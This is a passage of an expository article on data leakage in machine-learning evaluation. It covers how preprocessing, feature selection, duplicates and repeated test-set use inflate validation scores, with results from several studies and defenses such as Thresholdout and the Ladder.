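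The bias vanishes as the number of cases grows with the number of features fixed, because r² shrinks toward zero and the filter favors extreme values less. It is slightly negative by then because the −1 dominates. If the number of training cases n stays fixed and the number of features p grows, the bias grows without limit, roughly as p/n. But the outcome in this model is a sum over all p features, so its variance also grows with p, and the bias stays at about 1/n of the total error, or about 10% with ten training cases.

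This kind of bias can still lead an analyst who trusts the validation score to discard the better model. In an earlier version of the simulation, with 100 heavy-tailed features and 20 to 25 training cases, the regression's validation error was higher than the error of always predicting zero, even though its true error was lower.

The evidence from real data is more reassuring. Moscovich and Rosset drew small samples from a data set of 21,263 superconductors with 82 chemical properties. Their bias experiment used features standardized to equal variance over the whole data set, so the variance filter's ranking within a small sample depended largely on chance. On the original scales, the variances differ greatly, and the ranking is much more stable. When Moscovich and Rosset repeatedly drew 20 superconductors and picked the ten features with the highest variance, they got the same ten in 995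 of 1,000 runs. The held-out cases then have almost no influence on which features the filter picks, so the bias should be close to zero. Analysts would normally filter by variance only when the variances differ, which is also when the leak does least harm.

### Rescaling before a penalized regression

Lasso regression penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which shrinks them all and sets some to zero. The penalty depends on the units of measurement, so analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first. Moscovich and Rosset computed the standard deviations from all the data and then measured the resulting bias.

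With five features, the validation error was again higher than the true error. If a held-out case has a large value in some feature, it raises that feature's standard deviation. Dividing by a larger number makes the rescaled feature smaller, so it needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence, and the penalty shrinks this coefficient more. The model therefore underestimates the feature's influence on that held-out case. Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias is always positive for a simplified Lasso that treats each feature separately, on data without noise. With 10,000 features, the real Lasso no longer followed this pattern.

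They then tested whether the leak leads to worse models. For each simulated data set, they used 10-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty strength from 21 values, once with rescaling inside each training set and once with rescaling on all the data. They estimated each chosen model's error on a fresh sample 100 times as large as the original. Rescaling on all the data led to slightly worse models on average. The difference took 50,000 to 100,000 repetitions to measure and would be invisible in a single analysis.

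### Can the bias persist in large data sets?

In all these examples, the bias disappears as the number of cases grows and everything else stays fixed. Moscovich and Rosset constructed an artificial transformation to show that this need not happen. It leaves every case in the data set unchanged and replaces any other case with one fixed point, x₀. Suppose x comes from a standard normal distribution and the outcome y equals x. A linear regression learns this relation perfectly and has a validation error of zero, since the held-out cases are in the data set and pass through unchanged. For every new case it predicts x₀, so its expected squared error is at least 1, no better than a constant guess. This gap remains however many cases are added, even though the transformation never uses a label.

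Nobody would use this transformation in practice, but it shows that ignoring the labels isn't enough to make a step safe. What matters is how strongly a single case can influence the result. Suppose that replacing any one case changes the loss of the whole procedure, preprocessing included, by at most γ on any prediction. If no loss exceeds L, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between validation error and generalization error is at most a constant times

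γ·log(n + m)·log(1/δ) + L·√(log(1/δ)/m).

The first term bounds the effect of the leak, and the second is the ordinary chance error from having only m held-out cases. For an average over thousands of cases, γ is tiny. The artificial transformation has a large γ at any sample size, because removing a case from the data completely changes how the transformation treats that case.

Changing the number of folds does not fix the bias. In all of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, leave-one-out and two-fold cross-validation had biases of roughly similar size.

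### Principal components and normalization

Simulations can show that a bias is possible, but its usual size has to come from real data. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, compared cross-validation with a preprocessing step fitted on all the data against cross-validation that refitted the step in every training set. They report the relative reduction in the estimated error,

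1 − (error with preprocessing on all data)/(error with preprocessing inside the folds),

and set negative values to zero. A value of 0.08 means that an error of 25% would appear as 23%.

One of the steps was principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a few weighted sums that capture as much of their variation as possible. Hornung and colleagues applied it to 20 biomedical data sets, each with two classes and 30 to 121 cases, and most with tens of thousands of features. They fed the components to two classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and random forests. The table gives the overall reduction in estimated error with 10-fold cross-validation.

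| Number of components | Linear discriminant analysis | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 15 | 0% | 7.9% |

These overall figures are modest, but some individual data sets had a reduction of more than 20%. For comparison, using the labels to select five genes before the split reduced the estimated error by 61% on four of the same data sets.

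A likely reason for the optimism is that, with 50 cases and 20,000 features, each case strongly influences the components. Components fitted on all the data describe the held-out cases about as well as the training cases, but they describe a new case less well.

The other step was normalization, which removes technical differences between measurements of gene activity. Hornung and colleagues tested two variants of a standard method, robust multi-array averaging, on 12 data sets. The overall reduction in estimated error never exceeded 0.6% and was zero in most settings. Part of this method processes each sample separately, so it can't leak, and neither can taking logarithms or converting units. The part that combines samples gives them all the same distribution of values, and one sample among dozens barely changes that distribution.

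The measure has two weaknesses. Because it sets negative values to zero, it can't detect a pessimistic bias like the one in Moscovich and Rosset's variance filter. The zeros for discriminant analysis therefore mean only that the leak didn't lower the error overall. The measure also compares the leaky score with proper cross-validation, not with the true error. Proper cross-validation fits the components on fewer cases, so some of the difference may come from less accurate components. This probably explains part of the result for random forests with ten components, where the reduction was 9.1% with three folds and 3.7% with ten. Without the three data sets that contributed most to this decline, the reductions were 0.7% and zero.

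In preliminary tests on fewer data sets, Hornung and colleagues found negligible bias from variance filtering and from imputing missing values. This doesn't contradict Moscovich and Rosset's simulations, because real genes differ so widely in variance that a filter picks mostly the same ones with or without the held-out cases, and because any pessimistic bias would have appeared as zero. The average effects of scaling and imputation are also close to zero in benchmarks on ordinary tabular data.

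### A small leak that changes the winner

A leak that hardly changes the scores can still change which model comes first. Yang and Zhao compared 81 combinations of preprocessing and classifier on the kidney disease records of 280 patients. They first fitted all preprocessing inside the training folds, then repeated the comparison on the same folds with preprocessing fitted once on all 280 rows.

The leak changed mean accuracy by less than 0.006. Changes for individual combinations ranged from a loss of 0.0087 to a gain of 0.0143. The rankings with and without the leak had a correlation of 0.952, but the top combination among those that kept all the records differed. Both top combinations used PCA and a random forest. The one selected with preprocessing inside the folds filled in missing numbers with medians, while the one selected with the leak used values from similar patients.

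When Yang and Zhao repeated the comparison on all 400 records, the leak lowered the average accuracy of the 54 combinations that kept all the records, from 0.9805 to 0.9792. On 280 patients, it had raised that average from 0.9748 to 0.9752. With 400 records, the leak also changed the top-ranked model from one that used eight named clinical measurements to one based on principal components, which would matter to a doctor who wants to know which measurements the model uses.

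One of the study's three ways of preparing the features used the labels to select the eight measurements, so the study isn't a pure test of unsupervised preprocessing. The classes were also easy to separate, so the leak could inflate the scores only a little, and the change of winner made little difference to accuracy. On 280 patients, the two winners scored 0.9940 and 0.9952, a smaller difference than the usual variation between folds. The leak could mislead a researcher who wanted to name the best method, but a hospital could have used either model.

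### Common practice and the cost of doing it properly

Preprocessing all the data before splitting is common even in prominent journals. Moscovich and Rosset searched *Science* for articles from January 2017 to the start of July 2018 that mentioned cross-validation. Of the 28 they found, 20 used cross-validation or a similar split to evaluate a predictive model, and at least seven of those 20 appeared to have preprocessed the full data set first. Three filtered categories by frequency, two standardized features, one grouped a continuous variable by percentiles, and one used PCA. One of the seven, a chemistry paper, stated that it scaled the data before splitting and mentioned the alternative.

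Moscovich and Rosset caution that they are not experts in most of these fields and may have misread some of the articles. They also didn't rerun the analyses, so their count measures how common the practice is, not how many results are wrong. Some software guides encourage the practice. The guide for LIBSVM, a widely used program for support vector machines, recommends scaling the entire data set before cross-validation.

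An analyst can't correct the score afterward, because the direction of the bias depends on the data, the transformation, the learning algorithm and the number of cases. But the analyst can avoid the bias by refitting the transformation on each training set, as with feature selection, and applying it unchanged to the held-out cases. If the training patients have a mean age of 62 with a standard deviation of 15 years, a held-out patient aged 77 gets the value (77 − 62)/15 = 1, whatever the ages of the other held-out patients.

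The analyst shouldn't preprocess the held-out cases separately, because a variance filter might then select different features for training and scoring. The model will also have to handle patients one at a time in use. Nobody can standardize a single patient using only that patient's data, so the analyst needs a stored transformation anyway.

With ten folds, the hospital team computes ten sets of averages and standard deviations, which takes a fraction of a second. All 30 configurations can share them if they use the same scaling. Repeating slow steps, such as processing raw genetic data, takes longer. Hornung and colleagues also mention steps that lack convenient software for applying a fitted transformation to new cases, and steps that a laboratory carries out before the analyst receives the data. In such cases, it is useful to have evidence that a particular step is harmless, as there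 is for the normalization method they tested.

Using all the features is legitimate when the hospital wants predictions only for patients whose features are already on file. It can include those patients when it fits the transformation. They then have the same influence on the transformation as the held-out patients had in cross-validation, so the score is a fair guide to how well the model will do for them, but not for patients who arrive later.

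## Which leaks inflate scores most when measured side by side?

The effect sizes above come from studies with different data, models and measures, so they are weak evidence about which leak is worst. A paired design allows a fairer ranking. The analyst runs the same model on the same data and folds twice, once without leakage and once with a single leak, and records the difference in AUC. In such comparisons, leakage from scaling and similar steps barely changes the average score. Leaks that use the labels of held-out cases or put copies of those cases into the training data inflate it more.

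Pairing makes small effects measurable because both runs share most of their noise. If each AUC has standard error σ and the two have correlation ρ, the standard error of their difference is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With σ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.95, this is 0.006. For two independent runs it would be 0.028.

### Two thousand benchmark data sets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compares leaks side by side on 2,047 public tabular data sets with two classes. The median data set has about 1,900 cases and 18 features. Most experiments used logistic regression or random forests with five-fold cross-validation. As a control, Roth compared pairs of leak-free runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The AUC of a random forest typically varied by about 0.003 from seed to seed, so a smaller difference could be due to the seed alone.

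| Leak | Mean change in AUC | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all the data | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| PCA on all the data | +0.001 | 1,930 |
| Scaling, category encoding and PCA together | −0.007 | 2,047 |
| Feature selection, fewer features than cases | +0.001 | 72 |
| Feature selection, more than one feature per ten cases | +0.018 | 49 |
| Stopping the training according to test scores | +0.008 | 2,047 |
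| Target encoding on all the data | +0.021 | 1,208 |
| Best of 10 configurations by test score | +0.040 | 2,047 |

Roth concludes that fitting label-free steps on all the data changes the AUC by at most 0.005. This holds for each step tested alone, but the chain of three steps changed the AUC by more than that, making the models look slightly worse. Target encoding, which was also fitted on all the data but uses the labels, raised the AUC in 80% of the data sets with categorical features. The effect of feature selection depended on the number of features, and it raised the AUC by up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as cases.

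To test the effect of duplicates, Roth copied some of the scoring cases into the training data. Roth mainly reports a standardized effect, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across data sets. With 10% duplicates, the effect was 0.37 for naive Bayes (a simple method that treats features as independent within each class), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest neighbors and 1.11 for single decision trees. A decision tree with no depth limit can fit every training case exactly, so duplicates raise its score the most. The AUC gap between decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 with 5% duplicates to 0.064 with 30%.

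On 777 data sets with classes of unequal size, oversampling before the split inflated scores about as much with SMOTE's synthetic cases as with plain copies (standardized effects of 0.55 and 0.56).

### Sample size and time order

Roth drew subsamples of different sizes from the same data sets to see how the effects depend on sample size. The table gives the mean change in AUC.

| Cases | Oversampling before the split | Best of 10 seeds | Best configuration by test score | Scaling |
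|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.247 | +0.137 | +0.115 | +0.005 |
| 100 | +0.212 | +0.105 | +0.083 | +0.003 |
| 200 | +0.177 | +0.084 | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| 500 | +0.109 | +0.060 | +0.049 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | +0.079 | +0.056 | +0.048 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.069 | +0.059 | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | – | +0.007 | +0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | – | +0.005 | +0.039 | 0.000 |

The rows up to 2,000 cases come from 239 data sets (206 for oversampling), and the last two rows from 152 larger ones. In the column for the best configuration, the leaky run involved choosing among several algorithms while the clean run used only one, so that column's figures aren't comparable with the +0.040 in the first table.

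Scaling had almost no effect even with 50 cases, while oversampling raised the AUC by 0.25. Roth nevertheless concludes from a regression on seven of the experiments that data set size explains almost nothing about how much a leak inflates scores. That regression fits one common slope to all seven, so leaks that have no effect at any size pull the slope toward zero. The subsamples are better evidence because they vary the size within the same data sets.

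If the data are ordered in time, random folds let a model train on later cases and predict earlier ones. Roth compared random folds with evaluation in time order, using training sets of the same size. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average. On 92 data sets of currency prices, where past prices should have little predictive value, random folds gave an AUC 0.006 lower.

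The average of 0.023 is a poor predictor of the difference in any one of the 14 data sets, since only 57% of them showed an increase. In a credit card fraud data set, the difference was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows, but 0.013 when Roth used all 284,000.

### How much of the 0.040 is optimism?

Choosing the best of 10 configurations by test score had the largest effect in the first table, but the 0.040 is not a pure measure of optimism. The leaky run picks the configuration with the highest test score, while the clean run picks one at random. Let s be a test score, μ a true AUC, w the winner and r the random pick. If the clean score is correct on average, the expected difference is

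E[s_w] − E[μ_r] = (E[s_w] − E[μ_w]) + (E[μ_w] − E[μ_r]).

The first bracket is the optimism in the winner's score. The second is a real improvement, because the winner is usually a better model than one drawn at random. Suppose three configurations have true AUCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and the test set is large enough to remove noise. The leaky run gives 0.90 and the clean run averages 0.80. The scores differ by 0.10 even though 0.90 is the winner's true AUC.

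Roth acknowledges this and estimates that noise makes up about 90% of the effect at the median size of 1,900 cases, but only about 10% at 10,000. The estimate assumes that all seeds produce equally good models, so any gain from picking the best of 10 seeds is pure noise. There is reason to doubt the estimate, because this gain differed between experiments. It was 0.045 in one, but in another it was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. With a gain of 0.016, noise would account for 40% of the effect.

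The seed figures also don't shrink as noise should, with the square root of the number of cases. That rule predicts that they halve between 500 and 2,000 cases, but in the table they stay at about 0.06. Between 2,000 and 5,000 cases they fall by seven-eighths, where the rule predicts about a third. This drop comes where the table switches to a different group of data sets.

A more basic problem appears when the leaky run has only one configuration to choose from. Both runs then pick at random, so the mean difference should be zero, but it was −0.021, and the leaky run scored higher in only 20% of the data sets. Roth attributes this to the noise of a single test score, but that noise averages out over 2,047 data sets, and the mean was still about 25 standard errors below zero (the standardized effect of −0.56 times √2,047). The two runs must differ systematically in some other way, perhaps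 in how much data they train on.

If the same offset affects the other results, choosing among 10 configurations raised the score by 0.061, from −0.021 to +0.040. The increases over a single configuration were 0.019 for two configurations, 0.043 for five, 0.061 for 10 and 0.065 for 19. Dividing each increase by the expected largest of that many standard normal draws gives 0.034 to 0.040. This pattern is expected when picking the highest of several scores with a standard deviation of about 0.037. But both noise and true differences between configurations contribute to that standard deviation, and the pattern doesn't show how much comes from each.

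A related experiment, which chose an algorithm by its test score, has an offset in the other direction. The AUC was 0.013 higher whether there were 1, 5 or 11 algorithms to choose from. With one algorithm there is nothing to select, and a single evaluation of a fixed model on a test set is unbiased. The 0.013 therefore probably reflects a difference between the two runs and is poor evidence about selection, although Roth explains it by saying that even a single evaluation on the test set is selection bias.

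The combined experiment is also hard to explain. Roth applied four leaks at once: scaling, feature selection, duplicates and tuning on the test set. In the median data set, the combined effect was 3% of the sum of the separate effects. Roth suggests the strongest leak sets a ceiling and the others add little. But the strongest of four effects is at least a quarter of their sum, so under that explanation the combined effect should be at least 25% of the sum.

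These doubts apply more to the selection experiments than to the results for scaling or target encoding, where the leaky run has no extra choice of model. They make it uncertain where selection ranks among the leaks, and the 0.040 shouldn't be used as a standard deduction from a score chosen on test data.

### Useless features added on purpose

A smaller comparison avoids the problem of unequal choice by doing no tuning at all. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tested five leaks on eight data sets with three models (logistic regression, five nearest neighbors and random forests) and five random splits, which gives 600 pairs. In points of AUC, where one point is 0.01, the mean changes were:

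- target encoding, +2.42 (95% interval 0.62 to 4.89)
- feature selection, +1.93 (0.63 to 3.39)
- duplicates of 20% of the test cases, +1.52 (0.40 to 2.80)
- scaling, −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03)
- filling in missing values with medians, −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.02).

The intervals are wide because Sharma treats each data set as one observation, and there are only eight. Results from different splits and models on the same data set are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

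For target encoding, Sharma added a random category with about five cases per value to each data set. The category has no relation to the outcome, so it can't help on new data. For feature selection, Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random numbers to each data set, and both runs then kept the 25 features most strongly related to the labels. These additions make each leak easy to isolate, but the averages don't show how much the same mistakes would change scores on the original data.

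Sharma then varied the number of cases per category, using logistic regression. Target encoding before the split added 5.87 points with about two cases per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten, 0.84 with twenty and 0.61 with fifty. This decline is expected because a case's own label counts for less in a larger category.

The results differ widely between data sets. The table gives the changes in AUC points, with the data sets ordered by the models' AUC without any leak or added features.

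| Data set | Cases | Clean AUC | Target encoding | Feature selection | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on extramarital affairs | 6,366 | 0.703 | +9.79 | +0.35 | +3.57 |
| Synthetic, 150 features | 800 | 0.735 | +4.40 | +3.22 | +4.82 |
| Synthetic, 20 features | 250 | 0.849 | +2.98 | +5.11 | +2.57 |
| Election survey | 944 | 0.957 | +0.91 | +0.97 | +0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,797 | 0.983 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
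| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.985 | +0.33 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 0.991 | +0.53 | +4.94 | −0.02 |
| Wine | 178 | 0.997 | +0.01 | +0.66 | +0.04 |

The survey on extramarital affairs accounts for half of the average effect of target encoding. Without it, the mean would be 1.4 points, lower than the mean for feature selection over the same seven data sets (2.2). The order of the top three leaks therefore depends heavily on which data sets are included. The gap between these three and the two label-free steps depends much less on that choice.

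### Predicting behavior from brain scans

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted age, reasoning scores and attention problems from brain scans of young people. Their features were the strengths of about 36,000 connections between 268 brain regions. The leak-free procedure kept the 5% of features most closely related to the outcome in each training set. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual values.

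In the main data set, with 424 to 605 participants depending on the outcome, the correlation without leakage was 0.80 for age, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.01 for attention problems. Using all participants to select the connections before the split raised the correlation for attention problems to 0.48, which made a model with no predictive value look moderately good. The same leak added 0.17 for reasoning and only 0.03 for age. It also changed the models' coefficients. Across the four data sets and three outcomes, the median correlation between the coefficients of the leaky and clean models ranged from 0.39 to 0.72, so a researcher could draw wrong conclusions about which connections matter.

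Repeating 20% of the participants in the data added 0.28 to the score for attention problems, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.04 for age. Splitting families between the training and scoring data had little effect, partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. When the data included only twins, splitting families added between 0.02 and 0.04.

One leak consistently lowered the scores. Researchers often remove the influence of head motion, sex and age by regressing every connection on these variables and keeping the residuals. When Rosenblatt and colleagues fitted this regression to all participants, the correlation fell by 0.06 for attention problems, 0.09 for reasoning and 0.02 for age. Moscovich and Rosset had shown in simulations that label-free preprocessing can make a model look worse, and here it happened on real data.

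### When a leak does the most damage

In all three comparisons, leaks that used the labels of the scoring cases, either directly or through copies, inflated scores far more than steps that used no labels. The amount of inflation depended on the strength of the real signal, the amount of data and the model.

A simple calculation shows why weak signals are so vulnerable. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same spread, and the class means lie d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2). If a leak adds an independent feature with separation b, the best combination of the two has separation √(d² + b²), and the AUC becomes

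Φ(√((d² + b²)/2)).

With b = 1, the leak raises a useless model's AUC from 0.50 to 0.76. For better models, it raises the clean AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, from 0.92 to 0.94, and from 0.983 to 0.987. The gain shrinks from 26 points to less than half a point as the clean AUC increases.

This fits the target encoding results well. In six of Sharma's eight data sets, the formula gives the leaked feature a strength, b, of between 0.6 and 0.95, although the inflation ranged from 0.33 to 9.79 points. In the other two, the clean AUC is above 0.99, and rounding makes the calculation unreliable. A small increase on an easy data set is therefore not evidence that the leak is weak.

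In *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026) predicted survival in 60 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, from 1,284 features of their scans. For death within six months, selecting features before the split gave an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.815 when selection took place inside the folds. For death within a year, where the signal was weaker, the AUCs were 0.816 and 0.593. Scores hardly changed for models based on a few clinical variables, which had no selection step. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from these figures because an image-processing error left many texture features with almost no information, which gave the leaky selection more noise to choose from.

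The amount of data matters most for feature selection. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) reports that incorrect feature selection raised the AUC of the best model by 0.02 to 0.149 on ten data sets of medical image features. The inflation was larger where there were fewer patients per feature (correlation −0.72). On 100 prostate cancer patients with 7,105 features, the leaky AUC was 1.0 and the clean one 0.854. The effect of target encoding depends instead on the number of cases per category. The survey on extramarital affairs could show the largest effect even though it was the largest of Sharma's data sets, because each of its added categories had only about five cases.

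Duplicates inflate scores more for flexible models than for simpler ones, but not every leak does. In Sharma's comparison, duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. Leaky feature selection added 0.74 points for random forests and 2.51 for logistic regression. A random forest can memorize training cases and so score well on their duplicates, but it may also leave unused many of the weak noise features that leaky selection passes on.

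### Why benchmark averages don't clear a small study

A leak whose average effect on benchmark data is near zero may still have inflated the scores in a particular study. The typical data set in Roth's collection has about 100 cases per feature, whereas the glioblastoma study had 21 features per patient. Many benchmark problems are also easy, so even a strong leak has little room to raise the score.

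*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) measured how much this matters for the hospital team's mistake of reporting the winning configuration's own cross-validation score. Radiomics is the prediction of medical outcomes from features computed from scans. For each of 32 radiomics data sets, the study ran the search on half of the patients and then scored the winner on the other half. Comparing the winner's cross-validation score with its score on untouched patients measures optimism directly, unlike comparing the best configuration with a random one.

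With five-fold cross-validation, the winners had an average AUC of 0.754 in the search and 0.662 on the untouched patients, an excess of 0.092. Repeating the cross-validation five times reduced the excess to 0.062. Nested cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.662, the same as the test result. On 110 benchmark data sets from the collection that Wainer and Cawley used, the average excess was only 0.008.

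The bias was thus about ten times as large in radiomics as on the benchmark data. The radiomics data had fewer cases, far more features and a weaker signal, with an average AUC of about 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the benchmark data. The search was also larger because it included feature selection, which the benchmark data didn't need.

Even within one field, an average can hide the bias on a single data set. In the 2021 study by Demircioğlu, one combination of feature selection and random forests had an average bias of −0.01 over the ten data sets, but +0.07 on the prostate cancer data. There, the leaky version misclassified 16 of the 100 patients, while the clean version misclassified 33.

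Analysts can also run a paired comparison on their own data with the R package described in *bioLeak* (2026), which fits leaky and clean versions of a model side by side. In its example, adding each subject's average outcome as a feature raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the folds kept each subject's records together. But on a small data set, the difference between the two versions is noisy. In Becker and colleagues' predictions of death within six months, the difference ranged from −0.037 to +0.250 across 15 test folds. A small difference in one such comparison is therefore weak evidence that a leak is harmless, and the analyst already has the clean score to report.

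## Why does repeated use make a test set unreliable?

An analyst who sees a test score and then changes the model has used the test cases to build the next model. The next model's score on the same cases is therefore not an unbiased estimate. This can happen even if the analyst never sees a test case or its label, because the scores carry information about the labels. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine learning competitions, in which each team has the training data, repeatedly submits models, and learns how well each model does on a fixed hidden data set.

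The damage depends less on how many models the analyst tests than on whether the scores influence later models.

### Many models fixed in advance

Suppose an analyst writes down k models before anyone scores them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test accuracy s of one model can stray from its true accuracy μ on n independent cases:

P(|s − μ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities. This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

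ε = √(log(2k/δ)/(2n))

of the truth, where log is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It holds for all the models at once, so it also holds for whichever one has the highest score. To keep the error constant, the number of test cases only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of models.

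### A majority vote of random guesses

Now suppose the labels of the 10,000 test cases are coin flips, so that no model can have a true accuracy other than 50%. An analyst who sees only the scores can still produce a model that appears to be much better:

1. Make 1,000 rules that guess the label of any case at random, and submit each one.
2. Invert every rule that scored below 50%, so that it always guesses the opposite.
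3. Combine the rules by majority vote and submit the result.

The score of a random rule has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.5 percentage points. After the inversions, every rule scores at least 50%. The average excess is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points, so the rules are right on about 50.4% of the test cases on average.

For a typical test case, the right label then leads by an average of

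k·√(2/(πn)) = 1,000 × 0.008 = 8 votes,

with a standard deviation of about √k = 32 votes. The majority is right when the lead is positive, so its accuracy on the test set is

Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n).

Suppose 1,000 rules guess at random between two labels on a test set of 10,000 cases. If every rule that scores below 50% is inverted, a majority vote of the rules scores about 60% on that test set. This approximation holds when there are far fewer rules than cases. On new cases, the inverted rules are still guessing at random, so the majority vote is right 50% of the time.

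The limit of 2.3 points applies to the 1,000 random rules, the best of which scores about 51.6%, but not to the majority vote, because nobody could have specified that model before seeing the scores. A single adaptive step produced an error of 10 points.

Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that, with k submissions and n test cases, the bias is of order √(k/n) for a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring rules instead of inverting them. Keeping the bias constant therefore requires the test set to grow in proportion to the number of submissions. Rounding the scores helps little unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases. The competition platform Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to help much.

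The attack is artificial, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that it resembles the common practice of combining selected models. The attack is weaker when there are more classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that with m classes the worst possible bias is at most about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, when k is well below n/m.

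### The same mistake in good faith

An analyst can get a similar result without trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features of pure noise. The analyst calculates each feature's correlation with the label on the training data and again on the test data, and keeps the feature if both correlations have the same sign and are at least one standard deviation from zero. From those features, the analyst picks the 500 with the strongest training correlations and adds them up, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

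The resulting classifier had an accuracy of over 63% on both the training and the test data, although its true accuracy was 50%. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. A normal draw that exceeds one standard deviation averages 1.525, so the selected features have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels. With 500 features, the accuracy should be Φ(0.015 × √500), or 63%.

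Checking the correlations on a second data set would have been harmless if the analyst had scored the finished classifier on a third. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation or the bootstrap would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to check the features and score the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose placing an algorithm between the analyst and the test data, which they call the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely but can learn about the holdout set only from the algorithm's answers. The algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

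1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it adds random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training accuracy.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
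5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a model is 71% accurate on the training data and 70% accurate on the holdout set. The analyst receives 71% as the answer and learns only that the two figures are close. If the training accuracy were 85%, the analyst would receive roughly 70%, and the budget would shrink by one.

This prevents the majority vote from getting an inflated score. If there are also 10,000 training cases with coin-flip labels, a random rule's training and holdout accuracies typically differ by less than a percentage point. The analyst therefore receives 1,000 training accuracies, which contain no useful information about the holdout labels. A majority vote based on them reaches 60% accuracy on the training data but 50% on the holdout set. That difference exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm returns an accuracy near 50%.

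The noise protects the holdout set when the algorithm does reveal something about it. Replacing one case changes an average over n cases by at most 1/n, and a moderate amount of noise hides such a small change. Differential privacy formally requires that replacing any one case change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, for some small ε. Anything the analyst computes from differentially private answers is also differentially private, so no model built from them can depend much on any single holdout case. This keeps the model's holdout accuracy close to its true accuracy. The limit on the bias from unsupervised preprocessing used a similar idea, that no single case should have much influence.

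For m submitted models, Dwork and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. Overfitting here means submitting a model whose training accuracy is off by more than τ/2. The number of holdout cases must be at least of order

(log(m/β)/τ²) · min(B, √(B·log(log(m/β)/τ))).

The number of models matters only through its logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance. The holdout set stops being reliable once the analyst has overfit to it too many times.

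The constants, however, make the guarantee hard to use. For 1,000 models, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout cases. In their own experiment, Dwork and colleagues got encouraging results with much less cautious settings, which the proof doesn't cover. Thresholdout prevented overfitting on the noise data and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the features carried a real signal.

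### The Ladder

In many competitions, teams submit only lists of predicted labels, so the organizer has no training accuracy to return. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this situation. It keeps track of the lowest error reported so far and has one setting, a step size η:

1. Compute the new submission's error on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the best reported error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
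3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a step of 1 point and a best error of 20%, a submission with an error of 19.4% gets the answer 20%, and one with 18.7% gets 19%. A team can't tell whether an unsuccessful submission missed the record narrowly or was useless.

The Ladder guarantees that the reported best stays close to the true error of the best model submitted so far. With a suitable step size, the difference after k submissions is at most of order

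(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder does not guarantee accuracy for any other submission. This limit is deliberate, because earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below the order of √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance. This leaves a gap between the error the Ladder guarantees and the lowest error that might be possible.

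The Ladder's guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 test cases and 1,000 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 15 points, which is larger than the gain from the majority vote when exact scores are reported. The guarantee is more useful when there are many more submissions. With a million, the Ladder's error limit rises only to about 20 points, whereas a majority vote of a million random rules would get practically every test label right.

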